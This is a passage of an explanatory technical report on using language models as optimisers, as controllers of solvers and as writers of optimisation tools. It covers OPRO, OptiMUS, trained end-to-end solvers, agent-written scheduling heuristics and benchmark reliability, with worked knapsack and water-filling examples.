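# Language models as controllers of external optimisers

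## What it means to delegate optimisation

Optimisation is the search for the best option among those a problem allows, such as the shortest delivery route, the cheapest production plan or the molecule that binds most tightly to a protein. Since the 1940s, a specialist has usually turned the problem into mathematics, and a computer program has then searched for the answer. Large language models are programs that learn from huge bodies of text and can write both prose and code. They can now propose answers themselves, turn the problem into mathematics and pass the search to an existing program, or write a new search program.

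The *optimiser* is the part of a system that chooses which candidate solution to try or return next. A *controller* is a language model that states the problem, picks and steers tools, and decides what to do with their output. In delegated optimisation, the controller uses an external tool as the optimiser.

### Objectives, constraints and solvers

In an optimisation problem, the decision variables represent the choices to be made, the objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, and the constraints are the conditions an acceptable answer must meet. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form: minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0, where x is the list of decision variables, f is the objective, and g and h define the constraints. An answer that meets every constraint is called feasible, and the full formal statement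 of the problem is called the formulation.

A small packing problem illustrates the parts of an optimisation problem. A bag holds up to 10 units of weight. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 30, while items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 24. The objective is to maximise the total value in the bag, and the only constraint is the weight limit. This is called a 0–1 knapsack problem because the packer either leaves each item (0) or takes it (1).

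A heuristic is a method that finds a decent answer quickly but guarantees nothing about it. The obvious heuristic takes the item with the best value per unit of weight first. A is worth 30/6 = 5 per unit, while B and C are worth only 4.8, so A goes in. That leaves four units of room, which is too little for B or C, so the method stops at 30. B and C together fill the bag exactly and are worth 48, so the heuristic loses more than a third of the available value.

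An exact solver returns the best answer together with a proof that no better one exists. One standard technique, branch-and-bound, splits the problem into cases and discards any case that cannot beat the best answer found so far. Here it is enough to split on whether A goes in the bag. If A is in, nothing else fits, which gives 30, and if A is out, B and C both fit, which gives 48. These cases cover every possibility, so 48 is the optimum. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three items to more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Good solvers skip nearly all of them, but some large problems remain out of reach. Xiu and colleagues note that practitioners therefore turn to heuristics on large problems, even though these generally give up the guarantee of an optimal answer.

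All of this assumes that the solver has access to the formula. In black-box optimisation, it must test each candidate to find its value, for example by running a chemical reaction or by training a neural network with certain settings and measuring its accuracy. Each test takes time or money, so the search is limited by an evaluation budget, which is the number of candidates that may be tested or the compute time that may be used for testing.

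### How an optimiser picks the next candidate

Bayesian optimisation is a method for optimising objectives that are slow or expensive to test. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for objectives that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 dimensions. The method uses a surrogate, a statistical model of the objective that is quick to evaluate and is refitted after each result. The surrogate gives each untested candidate a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. An acquisition function combines these into a score for how useful a test would be, and the method tests the candidate with the highest score next. A common choice is μ + κσ, where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose one candidate has a prediction of 10 with uncertainty 1, and another has a prediction of 8 with uncertainty 4. With κ = 1 they score 11 and 12, so the method tests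 the second. With κ = 0.5 they score 10.5 and 10, so it tests the first. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020) calls sampling where the surrogate is most uncertain exploration, and sampling where its estimate is best exploitation. The acquisition function has a known formula and is easy to maximise, which *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents as the central idea of the method.

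Evolutionary search works from a population of candidates and needs no statistical model. The best-known form is the genetic algorithm, which in each round selects good candidates, combines pairs of them (crossover) and makes small random changes (mutation). Each packing of the bag can be written as three digits for A, B and C, so that 100 means A alone. Changing any one digit of 100 gives a worse result, because dropping A leaves an empty bag and adding B or C brings the weight to 11, which is over the limit. A search that changes one item at a time therefore gets stuck at 30. If the population also holds 010 and 001, crossover can combine the first two digits of 010 with the last digit of 001 to make 011, which is B and C, worth 48. Whether that pairing comes up is partly luck, and the algorithm cannot prove that 48 is the maximum. Evolutionary search usually needs many more tests than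 Bayesian optimisation, so people use it mostly where each test takes little time or money.

### The same bag, packed three ways

In direct optimisation, the language model itself produces the candidate solutions. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) describes two versions. An end-to-end solver goes from the problem description to a complete solution in one step. The other version, which began with a method called OPRO, is a loop in which the model receives earlier candidates with their scores and proposes new ones. A naive one-step answer to the packing problem would be "Take A, since it has the best value per unit of weight; nothing else fits; total 30." A current model is unlikely to make this mistake with three items, but the same mistake among three hundred would be hard to spot. In the loop, a checking program would report the total of 30, and the model might try A and B, receive their weight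 of 11, and then try B and C. That would be the right answer, but the model would have no evidence that it was right, and the loop would continue until its budget ran out.

In delegated optimisation the model writes a formulation and leaves the choice of items to a solver. For the bag this is an integer program, a formulation whose variables must be whole numbers:

```
maximise    30a + 24b + 24c
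subject to  6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10
            a, b, c each 0 or 1
```

An exact solver returns a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, with value 48 and a proof of optimality. The model then translates this back to "take B and C". Its mistakes now happen earlier, when it translates the problem for the solver. If it had written 11 instead of 10, the solver would have returned A and B, worth 54, and certified that answer as optimal. This is a silent formulation failure, in which the formulation runs without error but encodes the wrong problem.

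In tool-making the language model writes a reusable program that does the optimising:

```python
def pack(capacity, items):
    best = [(0, [])] * (capacity + 1)
    for name, weight, value in items:
        for room in range(capacity, weight - 1, -1):
            total, chosen = best[room - weight]
            if total + value > best[room][0]:
                best[room] = (total + value, chosen + [name])
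    return best[capacity]
```

The program stores the best value found so far for each capacity from 0 to 10. For each item, it checks whether adding that item to the best packing of a smaller bag beats the current entry. When it reaches C, the best packing for 5 units is B, worth 24, so adding C raises the entry for 10 units to 48 and displaces A. The inner loop runs downwards so that no item is packed twice. The program finds the best packing for any bag with positive whole-number weights, and it can be reused on other items without the language model.

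### From calculators to controllers

Delegation has its roots in arithmetic, which early language models did badly. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was perfect on two-digit addition but got only 80% right with three digits and 9% with five. The remedy, developed at the Israeli company AI21 Labs, was a router that sent each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a general language model. For sums, the neural network only had to extract the numbers and the operation from the sentence, and the calculator computed the answer. After training on single-digit additions alone, the system added nine-digit numbers without error. When it did make errors, they came from the extraction. A version trained on problems written in digits got only 16% right when the numbers were spelled out in words. The calculator was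 exact but received the wrong input, and delegated optimisation typically fails in the same way.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) moved the routing into the language model by training it to decide which tool to call, when, and with what arguments. The tools included a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. A month later, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used the word "controller" for ChatGPT's role in its system. ChatGPT split a request into tasks, chose a specialised model for each from Hugging Face's public collection, had the models run, and wrote up the results. To make the choice manageable, the system filtered the models by task type, ranked them by downloads and showed ChatGPT descriptions of the top ones.

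Here, a language model delegates optimisation when the tool it calls searches through candidates for the one that scores best. None of the systems above did this. A calculator has one correct output for a given input and no candidates to compare. HuggingGPT chose among models, but by description and popularity, without measuring any objective.

### Who is really choosing?

In practice the roles overlap. A controller that receives "B and C" from a solver may accept the answer, edit it because the user mentioned that C is fragile, or override it and answer "A". If it overrides the solver, the language model becomes the optimiser for that step, even if the system's diagram shows otherwise, and the solver's proof no longer applies to the answer.

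An outer search can also call the language model as one of its parts. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possibilities by the model's role. The model can be a stand-alone optimiser, a component of a conventional algorithm that keeps control of the search, or the means of selecting or designing the algorithm. As a component, it might suggest the starting population or perform the mutations. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, combines the last two roles, since an evolutionary loop calls the model and the candidates are themselves programs. Researchers have also given language models narrower jobs within a solver. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) lists configuring a solver for a particular problem and discovering rules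 for which variable to split on.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools*, built a system close to the middle of this range. The language model reads a record of the search so far and chooses one of four strategies: rebuild the solution, repair a broken constraint, polish a good solution or escape from a dead end. A separate planner picks a tool that fits the strategy, favouring tools with large past gains and penalising those that have failed repeatedly in recent attempts. The tool then produces the new candidate, so the model guides the search without proposing solutions itself.

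On 0–1 knapsack problems, this system matched the reference solver, scoring 1.23 standard deviations above the average method, while OPRO scored 0.01. But a combinatorial bandit, a conventional method that uses no language model and learns which items tend to improve the solution, reached 1.22. The lead over OPRO is also weaker evidence for delegation because the limit of 60 candidates per run excluded computation inside the tools, which could improve a solution several times before it counted as a candidate. These results, from three random seeds per problem, support using search tools much more than having a language model steer them.

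Coding agents, language models that write and run programs in a loop, make the distinction even less clear. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code a scheduling problem with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations, and asked for the shortest schedule it could find. In the best session, the agent first wrote four programs that tried to shorten the schedule directly, but they only reduced it from 593,321 time units to 592,865. After 42 minutes it changed the formulation. It fixed a target length, gave each operation a time window that respected the target, and wrote a program to remove the clashes between jobs on the same machine. Each time the program succeeded, the target came down. The session ended with a schedule of 527,000 time units, against a lower bound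 of 522,298, the length of the longest single job.

The researchers classify this session as "the agent is the solver" because they had asked for a schedule. But a program chose the individual start times, and the language model contributed the reformulation that made the program work. By the definitions above, this is tool-making, although nobody had asked to keep the tool.

### What the Zagreb survey claims

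*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, June 2026), a survey from the University of Zagreb, gives the fullest comparison of the arrangements. It divides the field into direct, "tool-augmented" and "tool-creating" optimisation, which correspond to what this report calls direct optimisation, delegated optimisation and tool-making. It attributes the following strengths and weaknesses to each.

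| | Direct | Delegated | Tool-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution quality | Optimal at small scale | Provably optimal | New best results |
| Scale | Up to about 20 variables | Millions of variables | Grows freely |
| Language-model cost | High, many calls | Low, 1–10 calls | High once, then zero |
| Ease of audit | Low | High, through the formal model | Medium, through the code |
| Guarantees | None | The solver's, if the formulation is correct | None |
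| Robustness | Low, sensitive to the prompt | Medium | Medium |

Several of these claims about whole classes of systems already look too simple. The limit of 20 variables matches what the survey reports for OPRO, whose experiments used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, models from 2023. The same survey describes a small language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, that comes within 1–8% of the optimum on seven families of hard combinatorial problems. The 20-variable limit therefore probably reflects what prompting could do at the time, rather than an inherent limit of direct optimisation.

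Besides a correct formulation, "provably optimal" requires the solver to finish. Albrecht and colleagues ran CP Optimizer, IBM's commercial scheduling solver, on ten problems of the size just described. After 30 minutes on 16 processor cores, its schedules were still 2.6–5.3% above the lower bound. The program from the best agent session, run unchanged on the same budget, came within 0.0–1.6%. On two of the ten problems it reached the lower bound exactly, which proves those schedules optimal, although the entry under guarantees for tool-making is "none". The small packing program is also exact. A guarantee comes from the algorithm or from an independent bound, whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

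The agent-written programs' own weakness was specialisation. For a related problem in which robots carry jobs between machines, the agent wrote a program that treated it as vehicle routing. The program did well when the robots were the bottleneck, but on 21 problems where the machines were the bottleneck, a published method based on CP Optimizer beat it on 20 and tied on one. All of these were benchmark problems, many with a regular structure that the agents found and exploited, and Albrecht and colleagues caution that industrial problems are often messier.

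Peran and colleagues nonetheless consider tool-making the most promising direction, because a tool is the better investment if building it costs less than reasoning through every future problem afresh. The scheduling experiment allows a rough check. A fresh agent session for one schedule had a median price of US$12.72, while the session that produced the reusable program cost US$10.07. Counting that session alone, the program pays for itself the first time someone reuses it. But the session was the best of sixteen, and nobody could have picked it out beforehand. The fifteen sessions with a recorded price cost US$167 together, and against that total the program breaks even at about the fourteenth schedule, or after two weeks in a factory that plans its work every day.

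## A language model solving numerical problems by itself

The usual reference point for direct optimisation is OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a Google DeepMind method that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. The Zagreb survey later used the same main title.

### The OPRO loop

An OPRO run begins with a few random solutions and their scores. It then repeats these steps:

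1. A program writes a prompt that describes the task and lists the best solutions so far with their scores, from worst to best.
2. The language model proposes a new solution that should beat them. The program asks eight times, so that a single bad proposal does less harm.
3. The program scores each proposal and adds it to the record.
4. The loop stops when the proposals no longer improve or the step limit runs out.

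A person states the problem in ordinary language, the model proposes every candidate, and a conventional program scores them. Nobody tells the model how to improve on the old solutions, so it has to infer this from their scores. OPRO has no separate surrogate, whereas LLAMBO, a 2024 method, uses the language model as one. The balance between exploration and exploitation depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A low temperature keeps proposals close to known good solutions, and a high one spreads them out.

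The first test was to fit a straight line, y = wx + b, to 50 noisy points. The model saw only pairs of w and b with their errors, and not the formula, from which it could often have calculated the answer. All starting values lay between 10 and 20. When the true pair was (15, 14), inside that range, GPT-4 found it in 4 steps on average, after trying 17 different pairs. When the true pair was (36, −1), it needed 50 steps and 116 pairs. The error is a quadratic function of w and b, so a method that assumed this could have found the minimum from six well-chosen evaluations. The test showed that a model can follow a downward trend in a list of numbers, though GPT-4 did so inefficiently.

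The second test was the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with two simple heuristics. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion finds the point in the tour where each remaining city would add the least distance, then inserts the city for which that distance is greatest. The table gives the optimality gap, which is how much longer a route is than the shortest one, averaged over five problems of each size.

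| Cities | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | OPRO, GPT-3.5 Turbo | OPRO, GPT-4 | Solved to optimality by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5 of 5 |
| 15 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 4 of 5 |
| 20 | 16.0% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 2 of 5 |
| 50 | 19.7% | 9.8% | 133.0% | 11.0% | 0 of 5 |

The two successes at 20 cities took GPT-4 an average of about 195 steps, or up to 1,560 proposals. The models also made errors that a conventional optimiser would not, such as giving wrong function values and presenting an old pair as new. On a function whose minimum lies at the end of a narrow curved valley, they often jumped to (0, 0), where the value was lower than at the start, and could not get from there to the minimum at (20, 400).

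Yang and colleagues mainly applied their method to finding better wording for prompts, where the candidates are sentences and no solver exists. They were not trying to beat specialised solvers. On a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM 2-L reached 80.2% accuracy with the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", against 71.8% with the standard "Let's think step by step."

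### Water-filling by hand

In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) revisited the numerical question with newer models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and investigated why the answers fail. Both models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in October 2026, so its figures are a lower bound on what direct optimisation can do.

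The first problem comes from radio engineering. A transmitter divides a fixed amount of power among K parallel channels. Channel i has a noise floor fᵢ and carries log₂(1 + xᵢ/fᵢ) bits when given power xᵢ. The objective is to maximise the total rate over all channels. Each extra unit of power in a channel adds less than the one before, so it helps to spread the power, but the best allocation may give none to a very noisy channel.

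The exact solution is called water-filling. The channels are pictured as a tank with an uneven floor, whose height under each channel is that channel's noise fᵢ. The available power is poured in like water and fills the tank to a level μ. Each channel gets power equal to the depth of water above its floor, xᵢ = max(μ − fᵢ, 0).

For example, three channels with noise floors of 1, 2 and 6 share a power budget of 4. If all three were active, the water level would be (4 + 1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 4.33, which is below the third floor, so the third channel gets no power. With two channels the level is (4 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3.5. The allocation is then 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and the total rate is log₂(3.5) + log₂(1.75), or about 2.61 bits. An equal split gives about 2.25 bits, and putting all the power into the best channel gives about 2.32.

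The second problem maximises energy efficiency, the total rate divided by all the power used, including a fixed amount the equipment always draws. Suppose the fixed amount is 1 in the example. Using the whole power budget yields 2.61/5 = 0.52 bits per unit of power, but using only 2.26 units, split as 1.63 and 0.63, yields 1.79/3.26 = 0.55. The solver therefore has to find the best total power as well as the best split. The standard technique, Dinkelbach's method, starts with an estimate of the best ratio, solves a water-filling problem based on it, updates the estimate from the result and repeats. In these experiments it usually converged within 20 to 50 rounds.

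The third problem is a projection, in which the solver is given a target point and must find the closest point that has non-negative coordinates and satisfies one linear inequality and one linear equation. For example, if the target is (3, 1) and the equation is x₁ + x₂ = 2, the closest such point is (2, 0). A standard convex solver handles this easily, but the random instances match no named textbook exercise that a model might have memorised.

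### How far the models got

For each problem size, Guo and Bereyhi generated 30 random instances and asked the model to return only a list of K numbers. A program checked the format, the length of the list and the constraints. An answer that passed counted as valid, and it also counted as optimal if its objective was within 0.01% of the reference solver's. In a second setting, the model had up to five attempts. After each one, the program reported the fault in an invalid answer or the score of a valid answer that was not optimal. The attempts stopped once an answer was optimal, but the model was never given the reference solution.

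| Problem | Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rate | o4-mini | About 50% valid at 90 channels | Over 50% valid up to 130 channels |
| Total rate | Gemini 3 Flash | Over 50% valid up to 170 channels; none optimal from 190 | Over 90% valid at 200 channels |
| Energy efficiency | o4-mini | About 3% optimal at 40 channels | More valid and optimal answers |
| Projection | Gemini 3 Flash | Too few valid answers to analyse | 93.3% valid at 30 variables, 13.3% at 60 |

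Repetition could explain much of the seemingly large gain from five attempts. On the total-rate problem with 200 channels, Gemini's single answers were valid at least a third of the time. Five independent attempts would produce at least one valid answer 87% of the time if each had a one-third chance of being valid, and 97% of the time if each had a one-half chance. Guo and Bereyhi did not compare their feedback with five independent attempts, so it is unclear how much the feedback itself helps.

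The decline on the projection problem is more serious because it remains even after five attempts. When the equation could be off by up to 0.001, Gemini gave valid answers to 28 of 30 instances with 30 variables, but only 4 of 30 with 60 variables. A looser tolerance raised the share of valid answers, but the decline was no less steep. Most of the valid answers were also optimal, although very few answers were valid at 60 variables.

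### Right method, wrong numbers

On the total-rate problem, the evidence suggests that bad answers come mostly from carrying out the right method inaccurately rather than from misunderstanding the problem. Guo and Bereyhi print parts of two invalid answers for 150 channels and a budget of 60. The answer from o4-mini totals 60.45, and every non-zero entry shown is too high by between 0.0044 and 0.0045. Water-filling produces this pattern when the water level is slightly wrong, and over about 100 active channels the error adds up to the whole excess. Gemini's entries shown are correct to four decimal places, but its answer still totals 60.01. One line of ordinary code could have made o4-mini's answer valid and very nearly optimal by dividing every entry by 1.0075.

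The correct pattern is more impressive because the prompt's advice is misleading. The advice in the printed example is to balance the channels' "levels", defined as 1 + xᵢ/fᵢ, which water-filling does not do. On the three-channel example, making those levels equal would put two-thirds of the power into the noisiest channel and yield about 1.59 bits, less than the equal split. The printed answers follow water-filling anyway, so the models must have recognised or derived the method themselves.

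At smaller sizes, the common failure on both power problems was slightly exceeding the power budget. From about 100 channels, o4-mini's main failure on the total-rate problem was returning a list with the wrong number of entries. Gemini made this error only at larger sizes, but on very large problems it also added text or used the wrong separators. These are also failures of execution. A program that writes one number per channel would return the right number of entries at any size.

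On the projection problem, the most common error was violating the equality constraint. A summary of Gemini's reasoning on a 40-variable instance shows that it correctly derived the conditions for an optimum, in which each coordinate equals the target's coordinate minus a multiple of the constraint's coefficient, or zero if that is negative. It then began searching for the right multiple by hand but reached its limit on reasoning text before finishing. Guo and Bereyhi attribute the better results on the total-rate problem to its familiar structure. But that problem also requires less precision, because a power allocation can fall slightly short of its budget and still be valid, whereas a projection that misses its equation in either direction is invalid. The experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of the need for precision.

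The results for energy efficiency are the least clear. At 40 channels, o4-mini reached the optimum in about one instance in 30. The model may have given valid but poor answers because it did not account for the need to leave some power unused, or because it did but stopped the calculation too early. The reported rates do not distinguish between these causes.

Better arithmetic would not fix every error. *OPT-Engine* (2026) tested language models on increasingly complex versions of ten standard problems from operations research, the study of planning and allocation decisions. Reasoning in text alone became unreliable as the problems grew more complex. Computational tools helped the models with individual calculations, but their answers still broke constraints that apply to the solution as a whole. A calculator can check a running total, but choosing 60 numbers that satisfy several conditions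 at once requires a search or an algorithm.

Even the strongest newer models, when optimising directly, can do very well on one problem and worse than random search on another. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) compares three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with Bayesian optimisation and random search. On one test problem, all three models ended their multi-turn runs with an error of 0.000003 or less, compared with 0.026 for Bayesian optimisation. On another problem in the same setting, most of the models' runs ended with errors above 1, while Bayesian optimisation reached about 0.001 and random search about 0.2. A user without a reference solution may not know whether the model has done well or badly.

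### Is twenty variables the limit?

The Zagreb survey set its limit at 20 variables, the size at which farthest insertion overtook GPT-4. This no longer holds as a general limit, because Gemini 3 Flash gave valid answers to more than half of the total-rate instances with 170 variables, in one attempt and without a search loop.

The number of variables is also a poor measure of difficulty. A common formulation gives each of the 190 possible links between twenty cities its own yes-or-no variable. The total-rate problem with 170 channels effectively has one unknown, the water level, and once that is known each entry takes a single subtraction. The projection problem has two such unknowns and a stricter test, and Gemini's reliability on it fell sharply between 30 and 60 variables. Difficulty depends first on how much searching and exact calculation the problem requires, and then on how long a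 list the model has to write without a mistake.

Delegating to a solver is still the obvious choice for problems like these three. The reference solvers typically finish in milliseconds and return the right number of values every time, while the language models take seconds or longer. Guo and Bereyhi recommend using the language model to interpret the problem and suggest solutions, and leaving feasibility and optimality to conventional algorithms.

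### Training a model on a solver's answers

Prompting can only use what a model has already learned. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the small model mentioned in the Zagreb survey to write down solutions directly. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it on seven families of problems covering routing, scheduling and the selection of points in a network.

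Specialised solvers solved 500,000 random instances of each problem. The model learned to produce the solver's answer without intermediate reasoning from a description in words, which included a few hints, such as each city's two nearest neighbours. After this stage, many of the answers were slightly too greedy, like the overspent power budgets. In the orienteering problem, where a traveller collects as much value as possible within a distance limit, the routes often ran a little over the limit, and only 54% were feasible.

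A second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The model wrote eight answers to each instance. Each answer earned points for every constraint it met, plus 1/(1 + gap) for closeness to the optimum, so a gap of 25% earned 0.8. Training then favoured the answers that scored above the average of their eight. The share of feasible routes rose to 92% for orienteering and from 59% to 80% for vehicle routing. When the trained model was in use, a program drew eight answers from it and kept the best feasible one. This brought feasibility to 100% on six of the seven problems and 94% on the other.

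The table compares the resulting gaps with those of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, given about the same time (11 seconds). It also includes gaps for specialised heuristics where Jiang and colleagues report them. A negative gap means the method found a better solution than the reference.

| Problem | Trained model | Gurobi | Specialised heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 1.07% | 1.82% | 0.00% |
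| Vehicle routing | 4.53% | 35.09% | −0.19% |
| Orienteering | 1.85% | 21.96% | 1.60% |
| Independent set | 1.04% | 0.00% | – |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 1.03% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 8.20% | 2.45% | – |

On the seventh problem, vertex cover, the model's gap was 1.29%. The model beat Gurobi on all three routing problems, but that result depends on the time limit and on the formulation Gurobi was given. For vehicle routing, Gurobi was given a classical formulation with three indices per variable. A conventional program can do better than Gurobi did here, since the specialised heuristic won every comparison in which it appeared.

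Performance also fell as the problems grew. The travelling-salesman gap rose from 0.14% at 10–30 cities to 1.34% at 70–100, which is still very good. For job-shop scheduling, the gap rose from 2.86% on the smallest problems to 16.25% on the largest, which had up to 20 jobs and 20 machines. Drawing 64 answers instead of eight reduced the gap on the largest problems to 11.63%. On a standard benchmark with 20 jobs and 20 machines, or 400 operations, the gap was 20% even with 64 answers. The commercial solver that Albrecht and colleagues tested came much closer to the optimum on far larger problems, although those had a different structure.

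Jiang and colleagues also report large margins over models that they prompted but did not train. OpenAI's o1 returned feasible tours for only 54% of the travelling-salesman instances. On a 48-city problem, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, considered nearest neighbour, spanning trees and other known techniques, got stuck several times and returned a route that visited some cities twice. The comparison with OPRO is less informative because it used DeepSeek-V3 and only four rounds, whereas GPT-4 had needed almost 200 steps for its successes on 20-city problems.

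The trained model answers questions without running a solver, so this is direct optimisation. But it learned this skill from millions of solver-produced answers, and adding a new kind of problem in the same way requires a solver that can already handle it. The user can describe problems in plain language and avoids solver-backed formulation, which risks encoding the wrong problem, but gives up the proof of optimality.

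Training a model only on solved instances also gives it no examples of problems without a solution. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adds provably unsolvable instances to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. When the model does propose a solution, that solution is only the starting point for a local search, a program that takes over the optimisation by repeatedly making small changes and keeping the improvements.

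## Turning a written problem into a program for a solver

A solver can rule out millions of combinations, but someone has to write the formulation first. *AI and the future of optimization modeling* (Udell, 2026) cites a survey of Gurobi's commercial users in which 81% held advanced degrees and 49% had specialised in operations research. Udell's group at Stanford built OptiMUS, in which a language model writes the formulation and the code to run it, and a solver such as Gurobi finds the solution, such as a route or a production plan. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, trained language models to write down solutions directly.

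### How OptiMUS builds a formulation

Udell's example is a factory that makes several products from limited materials, machine time and labour, and wants the highest profit. OptiMUS-0.3, the version she presents, works as follows:

1. The language model lists the parameters, which are the known quantities, and gives each a name, a size and a meaning. MaterialReq[r, p], for instance, is the amount of material r in one unit of product p.
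2. It splits the rest of the description into background, an objective and separate constraints, such as "the factory cannot use more material than it has".
3. It turns each of these clauses into mathematics and defines the variables it needs. With Production[p] as the amount of product p, the limit on material r becomes Σₚ MaterialReq[r, p] × Production[p] ≤ MaterialCap[r].
4. It translates each clause into solver code.
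5. A program runs the code. If the code crashes, the language model receives the error message and tries to repair it.

Long descriptions are harder, so OptiMUS shows the model only what it needs for the clause it is working on. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (Wang and Li, 2025) traces this to the second version, which added a graph recording which variables and parameters belong to each constraint. The third version added more error correction and a collection of special problem structures that solvers handle well.

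The error correction consists mainly of fixed questions asked after the extraction and formulation steps, such as "Is the value of P known or not?" If a small model has low confidence in its answer, a larger one can answer instead. In Udell's test, the checks changed 41 of 50 wrongly extracted constraints and only 7 of 226 correct ones. They also changed 22 of 26 wrongly formulated constraints.

The extraction checks and crash repair matter most on difficult problems. On NLP4LP, a set of problems from textbooks and lecture notes, OptiMUS with GPT-4o solved 73.7%. It solved 60.5% without the extraction checks and 26.7% without crash repair. On the easier NL4Opt problems, removing the extraction checks made no difference.

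Some mistakes don't stop the code from running. In Udell's demonstration, a planner wants to know how many tons of each product to make. The language model required every amount to be a whole number, which nobody had asked for and which could have cost the planner some profit. It also wrote "production cannot be negative" as "sales must reach the lower limit", but this did no harm because the problem had such a limit anyway.

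### What the solver certifies

While it maximises, a solver tracks the value of the best solution so far and an upper bound that no solution can exceed. The bound usually comes from an easier version of the problem. In the three-item packing problem, the solver might first allow fractions of items. The best fractional packing is all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 49.2, so no packing of whole items can be worth more. Once the solver has found B and C, worth 48, the gap to the bound is 1.2, or 2.5% of 48.

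Splitting the problem into two cases, one with A and one without, then lowers the upper bound to 48. This equals the solution's value, so the solution is optimal. If time runs out before the bound and the value match, the user still gets the best solution found so far and a limit on how far it can be from the optimum.

Now suppose the customer adds that B and C may not travel together. The formulation needs one more line:

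```
maximise    30a + 24b + 24c
subject to  6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10
            b + c ≤ 1               ← the new rule
            a, b, c each 0 or 1
```

With this line, the optimum is A alone, worth 30. If the language model leaves the line out, the solver again certifies B and C, worth 48. The proof is valid for the formulation, but the customer cannot use the packing. This is a silent formulation failure, and the wrong answer looks better than the right one. Removing a constraint can never make the optimum worse, so a high value is not evidence of a correct formulation. An invented constraint, such as the rule about whole tons, can instead lead the solver to certify a plan that is worse than necessary.

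A missing rule may also have no effect at first. If the bag held only 9 units, B and C would not fit together anyway, and both formulations would return A. The error would appear only when someone reused the program with a larger bag. Peran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a language model's formulation had the right optimal value with only half of the required constraints.

### Scores and faulty answer keys

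Most benchmarks nevertheless score a formulation by its optimal value. The two best known are NL4Opt, whose test set has 289 mostly simple problems, and IndustryOR, which has 100 cases from industry. Udell gives these scores:

| Language model | System | NL4Opt | NLP4LP | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 47.3% | 33.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | OptiMUS-0.3 | 86.6% | 73.7% | 37.0% |
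| o1 | Plain prompt | Over 95% | 68.8% | 44.0% |
| o1 | OptiMUS-0.3 | – | 80.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen1.5-14B, fine-tuned | LLMOPT | 93.0% | 83.8% | 46.0% |

These language models all date from 2024. Even then, a better model could replace much of the pipeline, since o1 with a plain prompt beat OptiMUS with GPT-4o on two of the three benchmarks. Adding the pipeline to o1 still raised its score by almost 12 points on NLP4LP, but by only two points, or two problems, on IndustryOR.

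The benchmarks' answer keys contain many errors. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found error rates of 54% in IndustryOR and at least 26.4% in NL4Opt. If each error made the expected answer wrong, a perfect system would score at most about 46% on IndustryOR and 74% on NL4Opt. Yet Peran and colleagues list a score of 57% for LLMOPT on IndustryOR, and o1 scored over 95% on NL4Opt. Some of the errors may leave the answer unchanged, and some researchers use corrected versions of the benchmarks. For example, *EvoOptiGraph* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, uses 214 cleaned NL4Opt problems. Two scores on NL4Opt may therefore refer to different sets of problems.

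### Code that runs and formulations that are right

*ReLoop* (2026) measures silent failures more directly. Its test set, RetailOpt-190, has 190 retail planning problems in which several constraints interact, such as storage capacity, goods that spoil, substitution between products and delivery times. Peran and colleagues rate the test set's answers as hand-verified. With DeepSeek-V3.2's code, the solver found a feasible solution to 173 of the problems (91.1%), but the formulation was correct for only one (0.5%). For Claude Opus, the figures were 137 (72.1%) and 43 (22.6%).

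DeepSeek's programs therefore ran more often than Claude Opus's but were correct far less often. A user who judged the two models by whether the solver returned an answer would have chosen the less accurate one.

These results come from February 2026. In May, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 again alongside two stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling, packing and puzzles, with 4,577 instances in total. Each model had to write one reusable program per problem in three ways:

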